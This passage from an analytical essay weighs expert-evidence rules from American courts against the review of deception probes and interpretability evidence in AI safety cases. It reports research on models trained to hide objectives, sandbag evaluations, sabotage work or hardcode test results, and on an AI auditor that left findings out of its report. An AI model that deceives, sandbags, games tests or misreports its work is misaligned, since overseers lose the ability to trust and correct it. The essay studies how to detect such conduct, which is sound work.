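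This is evidence of skill, since the teams were blind to the answer and the model resisted questioning. But the sample is small, and three successes in four are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of only about 25%. The teams also could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer, and it is hard to recruit many expert auditors.

Anthropic therefore built an AI investigator, described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, to play the same game repeatedly. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the internal readings led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and it confirmed this by asking the model. It solved the game in 13% of runs. Its main weakness was fixing on an early hypothesis, and the rate rose to 42% when the researchers pooled the findings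 of many parallel runs. Interpretability and the search of training data were key to solving the game. However, the researchers had developed the agent on the same game, so these rates may overstate its ability.

### AuditBench

Testing an investigator on one hidden objective doesn't show whether they would find others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's geopolitical interests, and faking solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. They planted each behaviour by training on either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour, then trained the models not to confess, using one of two methods. These four combinations of training, applied to each of the 14 behaviours, gave 56 models.

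The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target in every set-up, and in most it had one other tool. It then submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. The agent investigated each target 16 times with each set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
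| Having the target continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the target write the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not read the model's internals. The five internal tools together raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, they made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful in particular cases. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs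 to 8 by drawing its attention to features about AI governance. Three other tools did even better on that model.

Some of the failures were failures of judgment. On a model that hardcoded test results, the autoencoder identified a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this strong clue, the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for hardcoding. Steering for honesty often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agents wasted time on them. A tool can therefore work as designed and still lead its user to the wrong answer, so a proficiency test has to cover the analyst and the tool together.

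AuditBench does not measure false accusations. Every model had a planted behaviour, and an agent was not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth was right. An agent could therefore do well by suspecting every model of many behaviours, much as Laken's second scan of Semrau would have identified liars but also labelled nearly all honest people as liars.

### Tests that include innocent models

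*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during an evaluation, without falsely accusing benign models. A red team at the UK's AI Security Institute prepared two sandbagging models and three benign ones, and gave some of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team had 160 person-hours to tell the sandbagging models from the benign ones using transcripts, prompts and deception probes, without training the models.

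The blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three benign models. Coin tosses would average 2.5 correct. The probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also triggered them on benign models, and the team found the readings hard to calibrate and trust. In a second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too. The team still classified only two of the five correctly.

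After the game, the two teams tried sparse autoencoders and other tools when they already knew the answers, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues warn that this is not strong evidence that those tools would have won the game. The same caution applies whenever an analyst interprets a model's features after learning what the model was trained to do. The game also had only one blue team and too few models to estimate an error rate.

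An auditor did much better in an easier test, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two benign versions. An AI agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model, and a human auditor had two hours to reach a verdict using the results. The auditor got all five right, a result that coin tosses would produce one time in 32. The audit examined the models' behaviour rather than their internal activity, so it is evidence of the auditor's skill but not of skill at reading features.

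### From planted traits to natural ones

A developer with good scores in such games would still have to show that the scores apply to traits nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit than natural cases, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of the model, while a trait that emerges in ordinary training may be more diffuse. Taylor and colleagues note that a model deliberately trained to cheat may instead be harder to catch than one that picked up the habit by accident and reasons about it openly. A model may also not hold the belief that researchers tried to plant, as earlier work on lie detectors found.

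AuditBench gives a more direct reason to doubt that skill transfers. Averaged over all the tools, agents succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest of the four types of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although the planted behaviours were the same. If skill transfers this poorly between two ways of planting a behaviour, a reviewer should not assume that it transfers to behaviours that nobody planted.

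Anthropic credits its red-teaming agent with finding natural traits in Claude 4, including a tendency researchers named the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. But nobody knows how many natural traits the audits missed, so these findings can't be used to calculate a success rate.

A useful test for the developer in the safety case would resemble the developer's own claim as closely as possible. If its analysts say that no cluster of features in the 500 transcripts indicates concealment, the reviewer could give them transcripts and internal readings from ten other models, without telling them which ones conceal something or how many do. Guessing would get eight or more right 5.5% of the time, so the analysts would need at least nine to beat chance at the usual 5% significance level. They should settle on their procedure beforehand, and a second team should take the same test without the internal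 readings, because the features have added nothing if both teams do equally well.

### When the investigator is an AI agent

Proficiency is much easier to measure when the investigator is an AI. Sheshadri and colleagues could run theirs 896 times with each tool, starting afresh each time, whereas a human team can play a game only once. The runs covered only 14 behaviours, so they are not 896 independent tests, but no human auditor has a record nearly as detailed.

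That record applies to one particular agent, with its model, instructions and tools, so a developer that replaces the model needs to test the agent again. The AuditBench scores probably understate what agents can do at the end of 2026, since much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available. A stronger agent might also learn more from internal readings, and the ranking of the tools could change. The scores are also weak evidence about people, because agents have some weaknesses that people do not, such as losing track of a long investigation.

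Running many agents also requires judgment, because the developer has to choose between their answers. If each run has an independent 13% chance of success, four runs will include at least one correct answer about 43% of the time, but the developer still has to recognise it.

The requirement that experts explain themselves is harder to apply to an AI agent, because its explanation may leave out what it found. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the AI auditor working alone would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly flagged sabotage by the other two in summaries of individual transcripts, but left those findings out of its overall report. The human auditor caught both by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. A reviewer should therefore ask for the transcripts behind an agent's report.

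A reviewer can also test an agent in a way that would not have worked on Carlson, by having the developer erase the agent's memory of a case and give it the same attribution graph with the feature labels shuffled. If the agent still reports concealment, it was not basing that conclusion on the content of the labels.

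## Admissibility and weight: whether to exclude weak evidence or discount it

When an analyst or an AI agent does only moderately well on blind tests, a reviewer can ignore its readings or give them less weight. In American courts, the judge decides admissibility, meaning whether the jury may consider the evidence at all, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

### Shaky but admissible

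In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court relied on cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions to deal with evidence that was "shaky but admissible", and did not expect judges to exclude every doubtful opinion. Many lower courts went too far and let juries decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly, although Rule 702 requires both before the testimony can be admitted.

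Furman traces part of the trouble to a gap in the Rules. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a proponent must show that evidence more likely than not meets the conditions for admission, but the Rules did not state that standard. Rule 104(b) stated a lower standard for some questions of relevance, requiring the judge to find only that a jury could reasonably believe the necessary fact. Some courts applied the lower standard to questions that called for the higher one. The 2023 amendment therefore added "more likely than not" to Rule 702, and in May 2026 the committee proposed adding the same standard to the general rule on admissibility.

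Suppose a judge sees a 30% chance that an expert applied a method reliably, but thinks a reasonable juror could be more confident. The judge must exclude the testimony under Rule 702, even though it would be admitted under the lower standard, which requires only that a reasonable juror could find the method reliably applied. Once the proponent has met Rule 702's standard, the jury weighs any remaining weaknesses.

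The committee's note to the amendment explains that jurors should not make the initial finding because they may lack the knowledge to tell when an expert's conclusion goes beyond what the method can support. The note also warns forensic experts against claiming certainty when their methods can err. Laken's claim that his test was "100% accurate" for truthful people is the kind of statement the drafters had in mind.

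### The case against exclusion

Critics of exclusion can build their argument from four premises:

1. A reading carries information whenever its likelihood ratio differs from 1.
2. Someone who knows the ratio can give the reading the weight it deserves, so a weak test changes their mind only slightly.
3. Free information, weighed correctly, never makes decisions worse on average. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967.
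4. A decision-maker who loses one piece of evidence will fall back on something else, which may be worse.

The law of relevance is already close to the first premise. Under the committee's 2026 draft of Rule 104(b), evidence is relevant if a jury could reasonably find that it makes an important fact more or less probable. Laken's 6% specificity limited the likelihood ratio of a flag to 1.06, but even that would arguably be enough. Rule 702 sets a higher standard for expert testimony, which the critics think discards information.

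Frederick Schauer, a law professor at the University of Virginia, applied similar reasoning to lie detection in *Can Bad Science Be Good Evidence?* (2010). He argued that how reliable a test must be depends on its use. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, but a defendant only has to raise one, so a test too weak for the prosecution may be strong enough for the defense. Schauer also pointed out that if the test is excluded, jurors will still judge whether witnesses are lying, often from signs that reveal little, such as nervousness or averted eyes.

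Likelihood ratios allow a rough comparison between the scans and jurors. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined about 200 studies in which people tried to detect lies without special aids. On average, people judged 47% of lies and 39% of true statements to be lies, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.39, or about 1.2. The scans in the mock-sabotage study do better than that, with a ratio of 1.5, if they catch every liar. The ratio falls to 1.07, worse than the average person's, if they catch only 72%, a rate that the small study could not rule out. Schauer was right that courts should make this comparison, but the fMRI research does not establish that scans do better than jurors. A jury would also add the scan to its own impressions rather than replace them.

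### When weak evidence makes decisions worse

Good's proof covers people who know how reliable their information is, and a reviewer of a deception probe usually does not know this. Suppose the probe missed 20% of lies in the laboratory, and is equally likely to miss 20% of unprompted lies or all of them. Its average miss rate on unprompted lies is then 60%. If the reviewer starts from a 10% chance that a transcript is deceptive, seeing no flag lowers this to about 6%.

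So uncertainty about the ratio does not by itself make a reading worthless, because the reviewer can average over the possibilities. But the "even chance" is an assumption that no experiment has measured. It may also be unclear which way the evidence points. *Beyond Liars' Bench* found that an ordinary probe ranked honest answers above lies when models denied knowing something. If a probe flags lies less often than honest answers, the absence of a flag is slight evidence of deception.

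Overconfidence can do more damage. Suppose the reviewer will accept a transcript as honest if the chance of deception is below 5%. A reviewer who trusts the laboratory miss rate of 20% would calculate a 2% chance and accept. On the uncertain figures above, the chance is 6% and the reviewer should refuse. Excluding the probe reading would have led to the right decision, even though it carried real information, because the reviewer would have stayed at 10% and refused.

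Experiments have had mixed results on whether people overvalue such evidence. In 2011, David McCabe, Alan Castel and Matthew Rhodes gave mock jurors a summary of a criminal trial. More of them voted to convict when fMRI indicated that the defendant was lying than when a polygraph or thermal imaging did. The difference disappeared when the summary included a cross-examination that questioned the scan's validity. This result gives some support to excluding weak evidence, because jurors gave the scan too much credit, and some to admitting and discounting it, because ordinary cross-examination corrected the error. In other experiments from the same period, N. J. Schweitzer and colleagues found that brain images had no such effect on verdicts. A release committee that hears only from the probe's builders has no cross-examination to correct this kind of error.

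The likelihood ratio also depends on what the proponent chooses to disclose. Suppose the developer tries five probes on a deceptive transcript and reports one that did not flag it. If each probe has an independent 80% chance of catching the deception, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. On an honest transcript, the developer will almost certainly find a probe that raises no flag. The favourable report therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.67, compared with 0.2 for a single probe chosen beforehand, and lowers the 10% risk only to 7%. A reviewer can correct for this only if they know that the developer tried five probes.

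Excluding a weak study also gives developers and future litigants a reason to do better ones. If courts admit weak tests and only discount them, a developer may decide that a better test is not worth the cost. An analysis limited to a single case misses this benefit of exclusion because it comes in later cases.

### Proposed Rule 707

The same dispute is under way over AI output that a party offers in court without an expert. Legal Theory Blog quotes Bellin, who illustrates the gap in the current rules with a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

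To close this gap, the federal advisory committee on evidence recommended in Furman's May 2025 report that proposed Rule 707 be released for public comment. The 2025 text applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" wherever that rule would have covered the same conclusion from a human witness (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). It exempted "simple scientific instruments".

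By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, doubted that courts would apply the rule consistently and pointed out that a Google Maps result differs greatly from a thermometer reading (AAJ, 2026).

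Opponents disagreed about whether the rule was too strict or too lenient. The Department of Justice told the committee that the problem had not yet arisen and that it would prefer no rule. In its notice *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation warned that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. Some commenters feared that parties would use the rule to offer AI conclusions without an expert whom the other side could question.

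Another objection applies to any attempt to judge machines by rules written for human witnesses. In testimony the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for its January hearing, a critic complained that judges would have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms suited to models and algorithms. The critic wanted separate standards for machine opinions, but the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, replied that the same output would then face different standards depending on whether an expert presented it.

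Federal defenders said they were already seeing such evidence. They distinguished between software that copies the contents of a phone and an AI tool that uses those contents to infer who a person's key contacts are. They thought the copy might need no expert but wanted Rule 702's requirements to cover the inference. Interpretability evidence divides the same way, into copies, such as a file of recorded activations, and inferences from them, such as "the model is not lying."

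On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It preferred a redraft with these changes:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments.
- The proponent must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, other proof will do, such as convincing validation studies.
- The proponent must give the other side reasonable notice.
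- It does not apply to facts so well established that a judge may accept them without proof.

The redraft's note concedes that a jury may find it harder to weigh AI output than testimony, because nobody can cross-examine a machine. It suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. The drafters therefore did not expect the decision to admit AI output to settle how much weight it deserves.

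Bellin writes that the 2025 proposal did not survive public comment, and would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what other people told them, to statements by AI. In Furman's account, the proposal could still be revived, because the committee kept the redraft for discussion in the autumn. Still, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the group Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ) listed whether the rule was needed at all among the questions for the autumn meeting.

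The committee met in Boston on 15 October. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule. Searches in December 2026 found no report of a vote on Rule 707 at that meeting, and Law360 reports that the project remains stalled. For now, judges must apply the existing rules to the evidence that Rule 707 would cover.

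### A reviewer who is both judge and jury

A judge who tries a case without a jury decides both admissibility and weight, as a release committee does. Appeals courts often let such judges apply *Daubert* less strictly. The Eleventh Circuit explained in 2005 that a gatekeeper has less need to keep the gate when he is "keeping the gate only for himself".

This assumes that such a judge can disregard evidence after seeing it. In experiments published in 2005, Andrew Wistrich, Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski found that several kinds of inadmissible information still influenced working judges' decisions. A reviewer who has read that a probe flagged none of 500 transcripts will probably find that result hard to disregard too.

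A reviewer can limit what a probe reading is used for. Similarly, under Federal Rule of Evidence 105, a judge may admit evidence for one purpose and instruct the jury not to use it for another. Such a limit is easier to enforce if the committee has to list the evidence for each of its conclusions in a written decision, because an outsider can then see whether it used the probe for a purpose it had ruled out.

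### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

The same probe can be good enough for one purpose and far too weak for another. Suppose it flags 1% of honest transcripts, and the reviewer initially estimates a 10% chance that a transcript is deceptive.

| Share of deceptive transcripts the probe catches | Chance of deception after a flag | Chance of deception without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 50% | 9.3% |
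| 30% | 77% | 7.3% |
| 50% | 85% | 5.3% |
| 91% | 91% | 1.0% |

If a probe rarely flags honest transcripts, one flag can raise a reviewer's estimate that a transcript is deceptive from 10% to 50%, even if the probe misses 91% of deceptive transcripts. The absence of a flag is informative only if misses are rare. For it to lower the estimate from 10% to 1%, the probe has to catch 91% of deceptive transcripts. Because the two results depend on different error rates, the reviewer can discount the absence of a flag more than a flag, though a developer might object that both should be discounted equally. The false alarm rate is also easier to measure than the miss rate.

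False flags and missed deception also have different consequences. In the earlier example of a million transcripts, fewer than 1% of the flags were right, but reading every flagged transcript is still worthwhile if finding one deceptive transcript is worth more than the effort of reading about 106. A reviewer who follows up a false flag may discover the mistake. If the reviewer wrongly takes the absence of a flag as proof of honesty, the inquiry ends.

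Schauer's argument supports this asymmetry. A developer who wants to release a model has to show that it is safe, and so is in a position like the prosecutor's. A probe's flag only has to raise a doubt, as a defendant's evidence does. Anyone who cites Schauer to justify admitting imperfect lie detection should therefore be more willing to act on a probe's flags than to rely on the absence of flags.

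This leniency applies only to starting an investigation. A final finding that a model is deceptive needs much stronger support, because the developer could lose a product and its users could lose a useful tool. In the sandbagging game run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the auditors wrongly flagged all three models that were not sandbagging.

### A graded rule

A reviewer could therefore decide which uses a reading is good enough for, and exclude it only from the others.

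| Use | Example | What the reading needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Choosing which transcripts to read | Better results than guessing on comparable cases, and a cheap way to follow it up |
| Corroboration | Adding to other evidence for the same claim | Settings fixed in advance, full disclosure, error rates from realistic cases, and a reason to think the other evidence fails in different circumstances |
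| Sole support | Establishing a claim that no other evidence supports | Error rates low enough for the decision even at the bad end of their plausible range, confirmed by people outside the developer |

The condition about different circumstances matters because two tests can share a weakness. Suppose behavioural tests and a probe each miss 20% of deceptive models and rarely flag honest ones. If their misses are independent, only 4% of deceptive models will pass both, and two clean results lower a 10% risk of deception to about 0.4%. If both miss the same models, perhaps because those models recognise a test and behave well, the second clean result adds nothing, and the risk stays at about 2%, as it was after the first.

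To grade the probe, a reviewer should set it aside and check what else supports the particular claim, even if the developer's safety case calls the probe "one of several lines of evidence". In the running example, the 500 transcripts also look honest to human readers. That is some evidence against clumsy lies but hardly any against lies skilful enough to fool a reader, so only the probe supports the claim that the transcripts contain no skilful lies. If the probe's sensitivity to unprompted lies could be as low as 50%, a 5% risk remains even when it flags nothing, and a reviewer who requires a risk of at most 1% cannot accept the claim.

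Critics of exclusion could reply that this rule repeats exclusion's error at each of its three steps, because a reading that narrowly misses a grade loses credit it deserves. This is a real drawback, and a reviewer who trusted the error rates could avoid it by calculating the risk directly instead of using grades. The grades are for reviewers who cannot trust the error rates, and they also show developers what they would have to improve.

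The rule faces a harder test when the probe raises an alarm and nobody can find a lie. Suppose the probe had flagged 15 of the 500 transcripts, all among 60 in which the model reported on unfinished work. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 honest transcripts, the reviewer would expect no false alarms or one in the whole set. Two people check the reports against the record of the model's actions and find no false statement. The developer says the probe misfired, and a critic replies that the developer built it to catch lies people miss.

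Under the graded rule, the reviewer can treat the flags as a lead and ask for an experiment that separates these explanations. The developer collects 200 new reports that describe unfinished work and that outside checkers have confirmed are accurate and complete. If the probe flags about 50 of them, the same 25% as before, it is probably reacting to the subject. The reviewer can then dismiss the 15 flags, and the developer has to correct its stated false positive rate for such reports.

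If the probe flags only two of the 200, something else distinguishes the original 15. The model may have left out facts that a supervisor would want, which a check for false statements would not reveal. The flags still would not establish deception, because they would be the only evidence of it and nobody has validated the probe on omissions. But the developer can no longer cite the probe as evidence that the model reports honestly on unfinished work. The reviewer could approve the release for other tasks and require a person to check these reports until someone explains the flags.

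That result may seem unfair to the developer, which would have avoided the problem by not running the probe. Other developers might conclude that it is safer not to run such probes. The reviewer can remove that incentive by choosing the required probes before testing begins and treating a missing result as a gap in the safety case.

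## Uneven application of Daubert and its warning for AI oversight

Reviewers can apply the same written rule far more strictly to some evidence than to other evidence, and American judges seem to have done this with the Daubert factors. The factors govern both civil and criminal cases, and a wrong result is usually worse in a criminal case. Yet several studies suggest that judges screen experts more strictly in civil cases and are most lenient towards experts called by prosecutors.

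### Risinger's count

Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, collected nearly 1,600 court opinions that cited *Daubert* between July 1993 and August 1999. Risinger read all the criminal cases, and a research assistant read half of the federal civil cases, drawn from the start, middle and end of the period. The table shows the share of challenges to experts that succeeded.

| Who challenged whose expert | Federal appeals courts | Federal trial courts | State courts |
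|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendant against prosecution | 6 of 67 | 1 of 12, in part | 50 of 211 |
| Prosecution against criminal defendant | 44 of 54 | 28 of 42 | About three-quarters |
| Civil defendant against plaintiff | Nearly two-thirds | Nearly two-thirds | 40% |
| Civil plaintiff against defendant | Just over half | Under half | About 40% |

Even the six successes in the first row had little effect. An appeals court overturned a conviction because the prosecution's method was unreliable only once, in a case involving a portable breath test. *Semrau* fits the pattern, since the court excluded brain scans offered by a criminal defendant.

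Risinger warned that these figures do not prove a double standard. Prosecutors may offer better experts. Appeals courts defer to trial judges and never see cases that end in acquittal. The parties also choose what to challenge, so their success rates can differ even when the judge applies the same standard to both. Suppose one expert in five is unreliable in both civil and criminal cases, and a judge always spots the unreliable ones. Civil defendants with good advisers challenge 25 experts out of 100, including 16 of the 20 unreliable ones, and win 64% of the time. Criminal defence lawyers without advisers challenge 50 out of 100 more or less at random and win 20% of the time.

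Daubert challenges are spread unevenly across types of case. In a study reported by Mondaq (2016), injury and other tort claims made up just over half of the cases with Daubert challenges but only 30% of federal civil cases.

### Later studies of criminal cases

*The Myth of the Reliability Test*, by Garrett and Fabricant, examines state criminal cases after 2000, when Rule 702 first mentioned reliability. It identifies 229 rulings that quoted the reliability requirements and discussed them at least briefly. In 34, the court upheld the exclusion of a defence expert, and in 16 it held that the trial judge should have excluded a prosecution expert. In most of the others, judges admitted the evidence by citing earlier rulings or the expert's qualifications. The sample contains only written appeal rulings, and Fabricant works for the Innocence Project, which represents people it believes were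 wrongly convicted. The article also cites a study by Peter Neufeld, but that study's federal appeal figures, 67 challenges and six successes, are the same as Risinger's, so they should not count as a second confirmation.

Comparing how judges treated one method in a civil and a criminal case avoids some of the selection problem. In 2015 a federal judge hearing a civil claim by a wrongly convicted man noted a 63% error rate for bite-mark identification and doubted that the method would satisfy Rule 702. Four months later, a Florida judge admitted bite-mark evidence in a criminal case and treated the lack of error-rate studies as irrelevant. Differences in the quality of the method cannot explain the contrast, although the courts were different and the federal judge did not have to rule on admissibility.

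Judges have become more sceptical of some prosecution evidence. Firearms examiners used to testify that a bullet came from one particular gun and no other. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024) calls a ruling that limited such testimony part of a "sea change". *Judging Firearms Evidence and the Rule 702 Amendments* reports that more than half of the rulings in its database came after 2010, and links the increase to critical reports by scientific bodies. Risinger's figures are therefore a poor guide to how judges treat firearms evidence now.

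### Whether Daubert changed outcomes

If judges apply the factors so unevenly, replacing the *Frye* test with *Daubert* may have made little difference. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, found an indirect way to check. A company sued in a state court can sometimes move the case to a federal court, where *Daubert* applies. If *Daubert* is stricter on plaintiffs' experts, companies should do this more often in states that still use *Frye*, and less often once a state adopts *Daubert*. The test compares two changes in the share of cases moved:

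effect = (change in a state that adopted *Daubert*) − (change in a state that kept *Frye*)

Cheng and Yoon first compared Connecticut, which adopted *Daubert*, with a similar part of New York, which kept *Frye*. They subtracted the change in New York from the change in Connecticut to remove trends that affected both states. They then extended the study to much of the country and concluded that a state's choice of test made no practical difference.

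*The Stricter Standard* (Jurs and DeVito, 2013) applied the same approach to about four million cases from 1990 to 2000 and got the opposite result. Companies moved more cases from state to federal court in *Frye* states after the federal courts adopted *Daubert*, and the effect reversed when a state adopted it too. Jurs and DeVito argue that the earlier study miscalculated the rates, and that the Connecticut comparison in that study shows a significant fall once they correct the study population. Their result shows that companies expected *Daubert* to help them, which is good but indirect evidence that it did.

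Cheng and Yoon describe a study by Jennifer Groscup and colleagues of 693 criminal appeals from 1988 to 1999, which found that *Daubert* had no significant effect on how often courts admitted experts. *Daubert* may therefore have made judges stricter in civil cases but changed little in criminal ones, which would help explain Risinger's pattern.

The Daubert factors may also affect judges' decisions less than their fame suggests. In a 2001 survey that Cheng and Yoon cite, state judges found general acceptance the most useful factor and showed a poor grasp of falsifiability and error rates. Reviewers of AI evidence who lack technical training could easily rely on general acceptance too, because asking whether researchers use probes is much easier than checking a probe's sensitivity.

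### Why judges might be uneven

One possible explanation is that defendants lack money. The National Academies point out that a judge need not make any findings under Rule 702 unless a party objects, and a public defender without time to prepare an objection or money for an expert may leave weak evidence unexamined. Garrett and Fabricant found that some courts rejected challenges because the defence lawyer had not raised the objection properly at trial. Failure to object cannot explain Risinger's figures, however, because they come from cases in which somebody did object. Lack of money might still matter in those cases, since an objection is weaker without an expert to support it, but the figures do not show which defendants had an expert.

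Judges also defer to familiar methods. In one fingerprint case, a federal appeals court relied on a long history of "implicit testing", meaning that examiners had done many comparisons and reported few errors. But examiners seldom learn the true source of a print in casework, so they could make errors for years without discovering them. Following earlier rulings saves time and treats similar defendants alike, which is sensible if the first court examined the method well. Familiarity alone is not enough, however, since judges have known the polygraph for a century and still mostly exclude it.

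*Is the Expert Admissibility Game Fixed?* quotes a harsher explanation, a 2007 hypothesis by the law professor Rozelle that judges tend to admit science that helps prosecutors and reject science that helps defendants, almost regardless of its quality. Evidence about psychological "syndromes" does not fit this hypothesis neatly. According to Risinger, most courts accepted it when defendants used it to explain their state of mind. When prosecutors used it, often to show that a crime had happened, the defence won at least part of the argument in 12 of 27 cases.

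Sometimes lawmakers chose the difference. *A Tale of Two Dauberts* describes how Georgia's code kept a much looser rule for experts in criminal cases.

### Diffusion tensor imaging and a completed checklist

A judge can also go through the Daubert factors one by one without establishing that a method works. In *Marsh v. Celebrity Cruises* (2017), a woman sued a cruise line over a fall. Her expert, neuroradiologist Gerald York, used diffusion tensor imaging (DTI), a form of MRI that maps the brain's white matter by tracking the movement of water. He concluded that she had a mild traumatic brain injury. The company called the method junk science but did not dispute York's credentials, according to Quimbee's *Marsh v. Celebrity Cruises, Inc.*

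The judge admitted the evidence. As Moriarty recounts, the ruling cited nearly 3,500 peer-reviewed papers on DTI, 83 of which used it to image traumatic brain injury. York estimated that he was wrong 1% to 2% of the time, and the judge described this as a "98% certainty error free rate".

York's figure was an opinion about his own accuracy. Checking it would require knowing independently who was injured, and ordinary scans often miss mild injuries. The figure also did not separate missed injuries from healthy people he had called injured, the same confusion that surrounded Laken's 6%.

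The 83 papers had a different weakness. Moriarty cites a review which found that DTI data could establish differences only between groups, and that researchers had not agreed where normal readings end. A clear difference between groups can be nearly useless for diagnosing one person. Suppose researchers scan 100 injured and 100 healthy people, and the two averages differ by half a standard deviation. That difference would be statistically significant, with a p-value below 0.001. But if the readings in each group follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the averages classifies only 60% of individuals correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. Eighty-three papers with this result would confirm that the groups differ, but they would not make the diagnosis any more accurate.

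In *Canyes v. Carnival* (2023), another Florida federal judge adopted the analysis in *Marsh* as "persuasive on its own terms". The National Law Review's *Federal Court Louisiana Admits DTI Diffusion Tensor Imaging Evidence* reports that a federal judge in Louisiana had earlier admitted DTI in much the same way, citing other courts that had done so. That judge left it to cross-examination whether the expert had followed proposed guidelines, although Rule 702 requires the judge to decide whether an expert applied a method reliably. When courts rely on another court's analysis, the number of rulings exceeds the number of independent analyses.

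Courts are not always strict in civil cases. In these rulings, they admitted weak evidence from injured plaintiffs. In New York, which uses *Frye*, one judge excluded DTI in 2018, and another admitted it in 2022 after an expert dismissed a radiologists' consensus paper as "used for marketing". The expert testimony may have mattered more than the legal test or the type of case.

A calculation supports Moriarty's point that small, unrepeated studies can satisfy the factors without establishing reliability. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and accept a 5% chance of a false positive. Small studies that detect 20% of real effects would produce 20 true findings and 45 false ones, so 31% of the positive findings would be right. With larger studies that detect 80% of real effects, 64% would be right. In both cases, a judge could truthfully say that scientists had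 tested the hypotheses and published the results.

A developer could complete the list for its deception probe just as easily. It could cite dozens of papers on probes, the probe's one false alarm in 1,000 honest answers, a written protocol and the wide use of probes in research. All of this could be true even if the probe missed every lie the model told without being instructed to lie.

### The argument for AI oversight

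The court studies suggest a warning for AI reviewers, which rests on three premises:

1. Reviewers examine evidence closely mainly when someone with the skill, access and motive to contest it does so.
2. A developer has all three when an outsider reports something alarming about its model. When the developer reports something reassuring, outsiders may have the motive but usually lack the access and often the money.
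3. Reviewers tend to accept kinds of evidence that they or others have accepted before.

If these are true, a developer's reassuring result will usually get less scrutiny than an outsider's alarming one, even under the same written standard. Suppose 20 of 100 results of each kind are wrong. If reviewers catch 15 of the wrong alarms but only five of the wrong reassurances, about 6% of the surviving alarms are wrong, compared with 16% of the reassurances. Selective disclosure would make this worse, because the developer also decides which results anyone sees.

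The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed and consists of individual cases rather than a count like Risinger's. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against releasing it because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic attributed much of this to a fault that it said it had fixed, and released a later version. Anthropic was right to look for a cause, but a developer has less reason to look for a fault behind a good result. Outsiders might have more reason to look, but they cannot repeat Anthropic's experiments on suppressing evaluation awareness.

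Other cases count against the warning. Anthropic published Apollo's advice in its own system card, and later disclosed the unwelcome result of those experiments on Claude Opus 4.7. In October 2025 METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of sabotage. It agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Outsiders also found the threshold error that had made Apollo's deception probe look better than it was. But they had access to a public model and code, and METR needed Anthropic's cooperation.

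The bias could also favor evidence that a model is dangerous. A regulator who expects more blame for approving a dangerous model than for delaying a safe one may accept weak evidence of danger, and so may some outsiders who build their reputations on finding faults.

Researchers could measure the bias directly with an experiment. They would write reports on probe results and give each reviewer one of two versions, identical except for whether the probe flags or clears the model. Reviewers would judge only whether the method was sound, because a flag and its absence deserve different weight as evidence. The experiment would need about 80 reviewers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 60% and 80%.

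### Remedies and their limits

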